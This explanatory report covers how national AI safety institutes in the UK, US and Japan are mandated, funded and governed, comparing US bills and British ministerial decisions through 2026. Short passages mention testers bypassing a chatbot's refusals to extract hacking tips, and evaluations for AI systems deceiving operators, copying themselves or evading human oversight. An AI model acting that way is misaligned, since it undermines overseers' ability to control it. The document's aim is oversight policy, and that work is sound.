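# Should a national AI safety institute regulate AI developers or promote domestic AI? Mandates and practice in the UK, the US and Japan

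## What is a national AI safety institute?

A national AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises its government on their risks. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the UK's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. Other governments followed, and a slide deck by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists ten members of the network through which these bodies share their methods: the UK, the US, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union.

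Governments have disagreed, with each other and with their own predecessors, about what a national AI safety institute is for. Some people want it to have legal power over AI companies, some want it to help the national AI industry, and others want it only to test AI systems. A government settles the question, at least for a while, in the institute's mandate, meaning the purpose, functions, powers and limits that a statute, an executive order or a minister's decision gives to a public body. The institutes' names have changed along with their mandates. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "AI safety institute" is still the general term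 for all of them.

### Why governments wanted testers of their own

In early 2023, a ministry that wanted to know what a new AI model could do mostly had to ask its developer, the company that had trained it. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had the models, the test results and most of the people able to interpret them, but they also had a commercial interest in the answer. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the UK institute to a Downing Street meeting that year between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of those three companies. Sunak recalled them saying that AI's abilities were accelerating at a pace that surprised even them, with profound implications for jobs and national security. He argued for a public institute on the grounds that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework."

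Checking AI developers' work takes people who could have done it themselves, and governments do not usually employ such people. The US institute recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had led research at AI companies. The UK institute paid staff below the senior ranks up to £145,000 a year in May 2026. That is a high salary in the British civil service, but according to The New York Times, many of the staff had given up pay packages worth millions of dollars.

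Secrecy gave governments a further reason. To judge whether a model's instructions for making a chemical weapon would work, a tester has to know what working instructions look like, and states guard that knowledge closely. Much the same holds for the more advanced methods of cyberattack. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, suggest that the institutes may have benefited from sensitive information that other government agencies would not share with an outside body. The staffing of the UK institute fits that suggestion: some of its people came from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The American arrangement is a little different. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence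 (CAISSI)* page, as it stood in late November 2026, has the institute work out test methods with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, but the evaluations of national security risk that it leads itself are unclassified. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the part of the US Department of Commerce that houses the institute.)

### What the institutes test, and on what terms

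The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models in existence at any given time. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley Park described them as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard rises with every major release, so a model that worried officials in 2023 may be unremarkable now, and an institute has to keep updating its list of frontier models.

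An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. In spring 2026, for example, the UK institute tested models' ability to carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. Because the task has countable steps and a human time for comparison, even an official who knows nothing about machine learning can understand the result.

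Institutes test a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and the testers try to get round the refusals. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that a team at the UK institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. The safeguard results need to be read alongside the capability results, because poor safeguards are only a nuisance if the model knows little, but become a matter for the security services if it can carry out the network attack.

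Testers prefer to evaluate a model before its public release, when the developer can still delay or change it and no outsider has had the chance to misuse it. This is called pre-deployment testing. In practice, the institutes have depended for it on voluntary access, which the developer grants by agreement and can refuse. This arrangement can work well, as it did with Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic did not make Mythos public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. But Anthropic did give access to the UK institute, the only government organisation outside the US to get it. The institute released its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

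In May 2026 the UK institute's researchers could examine the behaviour of leading models but still received no information about how developers trained them.

Companies agree to be tested partly because it gives them expert attackers who report faults before criminals find them. Araujo and colleagues point to another reason, the risk that a government will turn to stronger enforcement if companies do not cooperate. If this is right, voluntary access depends partly on powers that the institute itself does not have, and a government that permanently ruled out legislation would weaken its own testers' position. However, this is an inference about companies' motives, which they seldom publish.

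### The first wave

The standard description of the founding institutes is still an October 2024 study by Araujo and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They counted seven jurisdictions with roughly this kind of body, and treated the UK, US and Japanese institutes as a "first wave" that shared three characteristics. These institutes were government bodies built around technical specialists. They had a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, while ministries and other agencies handled general AI policy, and they had no regulatory powers.

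The study presents the institutes' lack of regulatory powers mostly as an advantage. A regulator needs procedures to keep its decisions fair and open, which slow it down, and powers over a large industry attract political fights. Without such powers, according to the study, the institutes could stay small and quick and could hire people who wanted to do research. The reasoning is plausible, but it rests on institutes that were less than a year old and had not yet faced a developer that flatly refused to cooperate. There was also little to compare them with, since the EU AI Office, which does have legal powers, had only started work that year.

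The institutes that shared this description were rather different organisations. By October 2024 only the UK institute had published significant evaluation work. The US institute had detailed plans and about a dozen staff. The Japanese institute had said it would not do its own research and development, and planned to draw on tests that foreign institutes had built.

Even the word "safety" had more than one meaning. The Bletchley declaration focuses on deliberate misuse, loss of control over AI systems, and dangers in fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. The definition in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) also includes fairness, privacy and transparency. An institute that uses the broader definition has a good deal of work that doesn't involve frontier models, such as advising a hospital or a robot maker on the quality of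 its data.

Critics quoted in the 2024 study complained that the institutes were too specialised and might neglect national competitiveness, or fairness and bias. They also said that the institutes duplicated existing standards bodies and that their closeness to industry might affect their impartiality. Araujo and colleagues noted that France was giving innovation more weight in its plans, and thought that a second wave of institutes might do the same. By November 2026 this shift had reached a founding member of the first wave, the US institute, whose tasks included ensuring American dominance of international standards.

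### Regulator, evaluator, promoter

Arguments about the institutes often conflate three jobs that a public body can do. A regulator can legally bind companies by making or applying rules, demanding information, and issuing orders or penalties. An evaluator tests, advises and reports findings. A promoter helps a domestic industry grow, compete or win customers through money, advice, technical standards or diplomacy. A promotional mandate is an instruction to do this.

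If testers found, three weeks before a new model's release, that it could guide an untrained person through an attack that shuts down a city's water supply, a regulator could forbid the release until the developer had dealt with the problem. It could also demand the company's internal test records and fine the company for disobeying. The regulator could do these things only if the law gave it those powers, and a court could still overturn its order.

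An evaluator with the same result could tell the developer, warn ministers and the security services, and offer to test the repaired model. It might also publish a warning, but a company that feels blindsided can refuse to hand over its next model. The evaluator could not stop the developer from going ahead on the planned date; someone with legal authority would have to act on its advice.

A promoter would treat the finding as a problem that an important industry needs help with. It could pay for engineers to work on the repair, or help local security firms build a defence and sell it abroad. It could also argue within government that a long delay would lose customers to foreign rivals. These are legitimate responses, and some would make the water supply safer. But a promoter has no authority over the release date either, and its role gives it a reason to dislike delays.

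Something close to the evaluator's part of this story took place in London in late November 2026. The UK institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, briefed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on the growing risks in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute's view was that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The institute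 had considerable influence for an organisation of its size, but that influence was over a politician, who made requests of the companies rather than giving them orders.

One body can do more than one of these jobs. The EU AI Office both enforces rules and evaluates models. The US institute combines evaluation with promotion. NIST lists among the institute's tasks both testing for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The Japanese institute says it aims both to address risks and to drive innovation in the use of AI, while JD Supra's *Post Election Japan* notes that it is not a regulator and issues no fines or approvals. A body has a dual mandate when a government instructs it both to promote an industry and to oversee that industry's safety.

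An institute without legal powers is not necessarily a promoter of domestic AI. The UK institute has no such powers, but the British government has mostly given the work of backing companies to others. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards, and a separate £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI firms. The people who test the models do not choose the investments, but the two bodies differ more in their tasks than in their ultimate aims, since the Treasury also argued that its security spending as a whole would give investors confidence and speed up adoption.

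### The three institutes in figures

Figures for the institutes go out of date quickly and sometimes differ between sources. The Japan AI Safety Institute put the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute at about 200 in March 2026, while The New York Times gave roughly 100 two months later. The lower figure most likely counts only researchers and engineers, because in June 2026 the UK institute itself said it had more than 100 technical staff and listed its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The institute's yearly funding is hard to determine. The New York Times reported £360 million in government backing, and the Treasury did not say how many years the extra £120 million has to last.

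The US institute's budget is smaller and clearer. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) put it at $11.0 million in June 2026 and reported a request to Congress for $28.0 million for the 2027 fiscal year. It is harder to tell who directs the institute. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave for the White House. By 8 November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), staff were reporting to the White House and the institute had no permanent leader, though NIST continued to list the institute as its own.

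| Institute | Founded | Parent body | Latest dated figures | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (November 2026) | Additional £120 million (October 2026); about 200 staff (March 2026) | HM Treasury; Japan AI Safety Institute |
| US: CAISSI | November 2023 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce; staff reporting to the White House (November 2026) | $11.0 million, with $28.0 million requested for fiscal 2027 (June 2026); about 60 staff (March 2026) | Gates and Szakal; Japan AI Safety Institute |
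| Japan: J-AISI | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency (July 2026) | About 30 staff, including part-timers (March 2026) | Japan AI Safety Institute |

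## How is an institute's mandate written, and which clauses matter most?

The legal form of a mandate determines who can change it. Ministers founded the UK institute with a policy document, and the US Department of Commerce set up and later renamed the US institute without a vote in Congress. Mandates like these can be written and replaced quickly. In 2026, members of Congress proposed three texts that would put the US institute's mandate into statute. All three describe the same small office, so it is easy to see what difference the wording makes.

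H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, is the shortest of the three proposals. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsors it, and in June the House Science Committee took up the version in its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) combines a mandate for the institute with shared test facilities, public datasets and research prizes. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) goes furthest. It is a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released on 4 June to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

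| | H.R. 9363 | Senate bill | Discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Measure risks"; "support activities to ensure continued leadership" | "assist the private sector and agencies in developing voluntary best practices" | "ensure continued leadership"; "accelerate the secure innovation and adoption"; "measure and mitigate national security risks" |
| Number of listed functions | 7 | 17 | 27 |
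| Compulsory for developers | Nothing | Nothing | Safety frameworks, release reports and incident reports, with fines |
| Money authorised | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | No sum in the title that creates the institute | $100 million a year, fiscal 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| Expiry of the institute's mandate | 5 years after enactment | None | 3 years after enactment |

### Purpose, functions and scope

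The purpose clause matters most when an institute has to choose among its tasks, as an office of about 60 people always must. The House's previous bill of this kind, the Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), aimed at American leadership in the research, development and evaluation of "the robustness, resilience, and safety of artificial intelligence systems". The long title of H.R. 9363 repeats that wording but leaves out robustness, resilience and safety. This changes the goal from leadership in making AI safe to leadership in AI generally, and a director who wanted to spend the year helping American developers could cite the new wording.

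The verb in a mandate matters too. The 16 June text of H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), required the institute to "ensure" continued leadership. The substitute text, six days later, required it only to "support activities to ensure" leadership. No office of this size can guarantee that a country leads in AI, so the first version set an impossible task that could also justify almost any help to industry.

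Sponsors may describe a bill in grander terms than its text supports. *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, presents the Senate bill as legislation to ensure US leadership in a global race. But the bill gives the institute the mission of helping others develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI.

The functions clause sets out the actual work. Under H.R. 9363 the director has seven duties:

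- evaluate and improve security measures against misuse, including theft of models and attempts to get round their safeguards
- set up a process for voluntary testing agreements
- evaluate AI systems from the US and from foreign adversaries, and look for security flaws
- support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards
- assess whether companies adopt those standards, and what stops them
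- compare AI progress in the US with progress in adversary countries
- do anything else that the institute's purposes require

According to its record of the meeting, the House Science Committee added three items by voice vote: standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models reach their outputs, and assessment of trends in AI systems that carry out AI research.

The Senate bill has a longer list of functions, but much of it is making tools for others to use. The institute would catalogue test methods, develop ways to label AI-generated content, write a toolkit for responding to cyber incidents, and keep a list of occupations that need AI training. It could also assess AI systems itself, using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". The discussion draft repeats most of these functions nearly word for word. It adds evaluating American and foreign systems, advising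 the president, and licensing private auditors for AI developers.

Duties in these texts usually follow "shall", which creates an obligation in an American statute, whereas "may" leaves the choice to the official. The obligation can still be loose. Under H.R. 9363, the director "shall" conduct evaluations, but the bill sets no minimum number and no deadline tied to a model's release, so one evaluation a year might be enough to comply.

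A mandate also has to define the systems it covers. The discussion draft defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone with the training records can apply that test, but it misses models that reach the same abilities with less computing power. H.R. 9363 instead gives the director 180 days to publish a definition based on capabilities that matter for national or economic security. Such a definition can keep up with the technology, but it lets the director, or whoever can replace the director, widen or narrow the institute's scope.

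The three texts differ in a similar way in the risks they cover. H.R. 9363 covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and risks to "economic security", which it doesn't define. A director could take that term to mean an attack on the banking system, or cheap Chinese models winning customers from American companies. The discussion draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. One of those ways is the model evading its developer's control. H.R. 9363 doesn't mention loss of control, so a director who wanted to test for it would have to treat it as a national security risk.

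### Following one test through the clauses

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may be able to break into hospital networks, and the director of the US institute wants to test it before release. H.R. 9363 requires the director to set up a process through which a company can enter into a "voluntary agreement" on testing, but the company can decline without penalty. Another clause denies the director "any regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority".

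With the word "voluntary" in the mandate, a later director cannot argue that a duty to evaluate models implies a right to demand them. Deleting the word would not make the test compulsory, because that would require a duty on the company to hand over the model, an official with the power to enforce that duty, and a penalty for refusing.

Suppose that the company agrees and the model breaks into the test network. The director "may" publish the evaluation, following NIST's internal review procedures where practicable, but anything the company supplied can become public only with its consent. The test results are the institute's own work, but a useful report on an unreleased model would probably draw on information from the developer, which would give the developer something close to a veto. The word "may" also lets the director publish nothing, so a statute with this wording would have permitted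 the halt in the US institute's publications in 2026. If the clause instead required the director to publish within 90 days, with security details removed, withholding the evaluation would break the law.

The earlier text of 16 June required the director, after consulting AI developers, to publish the standards and guidelines that the institute helped to develop. The substitute dropped that duty.

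The director has better access to the rest of the government. H.R. 9363 gives the director a place in any White House process on AI policy and permission to send assessments to the National Security Council without going through the commerce secretary. The warning about hospitals could therefore reach the president's advisers quickly. But no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information the company provided to regulate the company's related activities. A state regulator that wanted to act would need other evidence of the flaw.

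The argument for this restriction is that companies will share more if they know that nobody can use the material against them. That is reasonable, but developers have given the UK institute access without such a statute, so Congress may be giving up more than it needs to. Under the restriction, officials could learn of a danger and be unable to use the best evidence of it.

The same finding would be shared less widely under the Senate bill. The company would decide which of its material was confidential, and only the company and the institute could see that material. The institute could pass on "aggregated, deidentified information", which would be enough for a survey of industry practice but not for a warning about a particular model.

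Under the discussion draft, the company would have obligations of its own if it had trained a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. It would have to publish a report on the model by the time of release, including its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the institute, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The penalty could be up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a violation would count separately.

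None of this would require the developer to let government testers examine the model. The institute would do part of a regulator's job by licensing the auditors, setting their conflict-of-interest rules and referring problems to the attorney general, who could take the developer to court. But the draft bans governments from regulating a company based on information it has given the institute, and the company's lawyers might argue that this ban covers material in an audit. A court would have to decide unless another clause ruled the argument out.

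### The head of the institute and its place in government

H.R. 9363 places the institute inside NIST and requires the commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, to appoint a qualified director within three months. It sets no term of office or grounds for removal. In American law, an official who appoints someone can normally dismiss them too, unless a statute provides otherwise. The secretary could therefore lawfully dismiss a director whose findings embarrassed the administration or a favoured company. A more protective clause would give the director a fixed term, limit dismissal to neglect or misconduct, and require the secretary to explain any dismissal to Congress.

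The other two texts offer no more protection. The Senate bill gives the duties to the director of NIST and has no clause on appointing a separate head. The discussion draft has the commerce secretary appoint a director, again without a fixed term. It also leaves out the requirement to put the institute in NIST, so the secretary could set it up elsewhere in the department.

The two House texts also differ on who reports to Congress. Under H.R. 9363 the secretary sends two congressional committees an annual report on the institute's budget, its goals and new AI capabilities that could affect security, while under the discussion draft the director sends it. A secretary who sends the report can also tone it down. Neither clause requires the report to be public.

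### Authorised money and appropriated money

Congress normally funds an agency in two steps. An authorisation establishes a programme and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation, usually annual, then gives the agency legal authority to spend. PolicyRisk's *HR9363*, a summary of the House bill, notes that Congress would still have to appropriate the $20 million each year, for a total of $120 million if it funded all six. Funding for the last year, fiscal 2032, is doubtful because the institute's mandate would expire three months into it, in December 2031, if the bill became law in December 2026.

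Congress has already appropriated money for the US institute without an authorising statute of its own, providing up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. Congress could also do the reverse and give the institute statutory duties but no money to carry them out. Even the authorised $20 million is less than the $28.0 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027.

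Obernolte told the committee that $20 million was "insufficient" for so many responsibilities and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, saying the right amount would be clearer when the bill was ready for the House floor. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially paid technical experts. That limit may matter as much as the budget because AI companies pay such high salaries.

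The discussion draft authorises $100 million a year for only three years, and the money also has to cover the incident reports and the licensing of auditors. The draft would also let the institute charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend them without a further appropriation, so a hostile Congress could not cut off all its money by leaving the institute out of a spending bill.

### Where the bills stood in early December 2026

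None of the three texts had become law. H.R. 9363 had gone furthest. It was introduced on 18 June and the committee approved it on 25 June, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The committee vote was 29 to 0. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and the June vote remains the last recorded step for H.R. 9363.

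The Senate bill had moved less. Young, Cantwell and two colleagues introduced it on 26 February and it went to the commerce committee, according to the U.S. Senate's record. PolicyRisk's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* page still lists it as "Introduced".

In July, one part of the discussion draft became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described it as proposing audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. The bill was referred to two House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). A month later, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing for a committee session in September and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

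Time was short because bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Similar bills lapsed two years earlier. The Senate's 2024 version passed the commerce committee, and its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reports that it was left out. The House's 2024 bill also got no further than committee approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had endorsed the House bill, so opposition from the leading developers does not explain its failure.

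### What a statute would protect

The main benefit of establishing an institute by statute is that a president or minister cannot abolish it alone. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence", and by November the US institute had "Super Intelligence" in its name. If H.R. 9363 had been in force, the institute's legal name would have been the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Another act of Congress would have been needed to change that name, close the institute, move it out of NIST or remove the evaluation of American models from its duties.

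A president who disliked the institute would still have plenty of ways to weaken it. The commerce secretary could dismiss the director and leave an acting head in place for months. The White House could hire away the senior staff. A new director could test Chinese models thoroughly and American ones rarely, keep all the results private, and still carry out every listed function. Congress could also appropriate no money for the institute.

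A statute also makes an institute's limits harder to change. An administration can now start to change the US institute's role by rewriting its instructions, although it would need Congress to grant any new power over companies. Under H.R. 9363, it would also need Congress to lift the confidentiality rules and the ban on using companies' information to regulate them. People who hope the institute will gain legal powers may therefore have mixed views of the bill. The bill would expire after five years, however, so Congress would then have to either reconsider the wording or let the institute go back to depending on the executive.

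## How has the UK defined its institute's role since 2023?

Ministers have made every change to the UK institute's role since 2023, and no act of Parliament sets out its purpose. Conservative and Labour governments have both kept it as an evaluator. Labour also promised it a right to test models before release, then let the plan lapse. In October 2026 the government asked Parliament for new powers over AI companies in a cyber security bill, but these powers are apparently not meant for the institute.

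### From taskforce to institute

The institute grew out of a taskforce that was first meant partly to promote British AI. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. The government wanted it to work on safety, build up Britain's own capability in these models, and encourage businesses and public services to adopt them. By September the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its work had narrowed to the risks of the most advanced models. Two months later Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute.

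The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out the institute's first mandate in a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented it to Parliament as a command paper, which ministers can use to inform Parliament of a policy without a vote. The department gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advances quickly or unexpectedly.

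By that measure, the institute succeeds if ministers learn what a model can do before the model causes trouble, even if it does not prevent the trouble.

The department stated, "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." It added that the institute would not designate any system as "safe" and "will not hold responsibility for any release decisions". This was partly because an evaluation may miss some of what a model can do and may not be able to show that its safeguards work. The arrangement also has a practical advantage, since developers cannot advertise a government certificate and nobody can blame the institute for approving a model that later does harm.

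The department still expected the institute to help prepare for regulation. The institute's findings would inform ministers' decisions about AI rules, and its possible projects included methods for checking whether companies complied with them. It might also help set up a process for AI companies to disclose information to public safety bodies where existing regulators did not already provide one. The department pointed to parallels in cyber security, nuclear power and food safety. This comparison slightly overstates the institute's powers, because nuclear and food inspectors can demand what they need, whereas the institute's channels for sharing information were voluntary.

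The institute initially had three functions: evaluating advanced AI systems, researching AI safety, and exchanging information with governments, companies, academics and the public. The department chose four areas for the early evaluations. The institute would look for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or biological weapons, and test how well safeguards withstood attack. It would also look for signs that a system could escape human control, for instance by deceiving its operators or copying itself, and study effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy. This last area was dropped when the institute was renamed in 2025.

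Some of the taskforce's promotional purpose remained in the paper. The department wanted the institute to make the UK a global hub for safety research and to "pave the way for increased adoption of advanced AI in this country". But it expected adoption to follow from safer AI. The institute's role fell some way short of a promotional mandate, because none of its three functions required it to help British companies or give them priority over foreign ones.

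### Labour's promise of binding rules

The Labour Party went further in its manifesto for the July 2024 election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned legislation, repeated the aim in vaguer terms and did not include an AI bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government would put the developers' voluntary testing agreements into law and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that ministers fund and oversee but do not run from day to day.

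The two parts of the plan dealt with different weaknesses. Legally requiring developers to submit their models for testing before release would have ended the institute's dependence on their goodwill. More independence from ministers would have made it harder for a government to delay or soften a finding that embarrassed it. Either reform could have gone ahead without the other. Even together, they would not have let the institute stop a release unless Parliament had added that power.

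Neither went ahead. Ministers planned a short bill to require pre-release tests, but they postponed it and the plan lapsed. In 2026 Ritchie urged a government under Andy Burnham to keep the manifesto promise. Ritchie conceded that the 2024 argument for regulation had relied heavily on what AI might one day be able to do, but said the danger had since become real with Mythos, the Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws.

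Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos although no law required it to, and the company could withhold later models. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a later Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its newest model from the institute.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

In February 2025 the government renamed the institute and described its role more narrowly. Kyle (2025) announced the new name in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament: "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute." As a minister, Kyle could do this alone because the institute had no statutory basis.

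Kyle's main reason was that national security and protection from crime were central to the government's approach to AI. The statement opens with the government's plan to make Britain a centre of AI innovation, and Kyle argued that the plan could not succeed unless the government dealt with the risks. Kyle said the institute's work did not centre on freedom of speech or "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Other parts of the department would handle those subjects through a funding competition on fairness and work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI products do what their makers claim.

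The institute's remaining focus was "serious AI risks with security implications". Kyle's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry. It would also work with the Ministry of Defence's scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security.

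Kyle was only partly right when he said that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. The institute had worked on weapons and cyberattacks from the start, but the 2023 paper also made societal impacts, including bias and discrimination, one of the four areas for evaluation. After the change, a charity that wanted the government to test a model for discrimination had to ask another team, which did not have the institute's access to unreleased models.

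After the renaming, the institute's role still included the risk that AI systems themselves might escape control, although "security" usually suggests a human attacker. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility that risks would come "from the models themselves". He wrote that the government did not know the full extent of these risks but could not ignore them. This passage gave the institute's researchers enough justification to continue studying loss of control.

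Kyle also said that the institute would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download an open model, so the institute could test one without asking the developer, but it needed the developer's agreement to test a closed one. Kyle did not mention in the statement the binding rules or the arm's-length status that he had promised three months earlier.

### A new government in 2026

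Burnham became Prime Minister in the week of 23 July 2026 (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026). That month he set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. It was a different kind of body from the 2023 taskforce, since the institute already had the technical staff. The institute also had a link to Downing Street before Burnham took office. The New York Times reported in May that Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, was also an AI adviser to his predecessor, Keir Starmer.

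The new government also abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute since 2023. It is unclear which department runs the institute now. At the end of November the institute's website, where de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter to the Prime Minister, still placed it within the old science department. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a press release published on gov.uk on 12 October, lists the institute as a joint publisher with the Cabinet Office, the NCSC and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, but gives no parent department for it. The Cabinet Office coordinates policy across government for the Prime Minister, so the institute was at least working closely with the centre of government by then.

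The institute's place in government affects which MPs question it, because each departmental committee in the House of Commons follows one department. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, asking for an urgent meeting. The committee had first asked in July and complained that its request "went unconfirmed until this week". The delay may only have been due to confusion during a summer reorganisation. Still, if a statute had required the institute to report to Parliament every year, the committee would have had less need to chase a meeting.

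The institute's work expanded again in October. The Cabinet Office announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, after working with developers and the US government. It also said that the institute and the NCSC were planning how Britain should respond to a serious incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies that governments usually prepare for. According to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the institute would also have a significant part in developing technical standards.

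Kanishka Narayan, who attended cabinet as AI minister, gave that speech on the day of the announcement. He compared the government's task to the founding of the factory inspectorate in 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The four inspectors, responsible for thousands of mills, were a modest start.

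Narayan used the comparison to make a good argument for technical expertise, then praised the institute's more than one hundred experts. But the inspectors of 1833 also had legal powers to enter a mill and make rules that bound its owner. The institute has far more expertise than the first inspectors but no law to enforce, which is the reverse of the problem Narayan described. Narayan's message to developers that day was an appeal: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

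Narayan also promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and pressure to do so had been building. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security. Three days later, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut dangerous systems down. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as these calls grew louder, because it also keeps the UK in touch with the US and China as they develop more powerful systems.

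### The AI amendment to the cyber security bill

The government used the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, instead of reviving its plan for an AI bill. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and fines for breaking the rules would rise, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

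On 12 October the Cabinet Office said that the government would consider changing the bill to cover AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. It also wanted a way to identify and report near misses. For example, if an AI agent got into a hospital's network but did no damage, officials would want to know how it had got in before another agent did the same.

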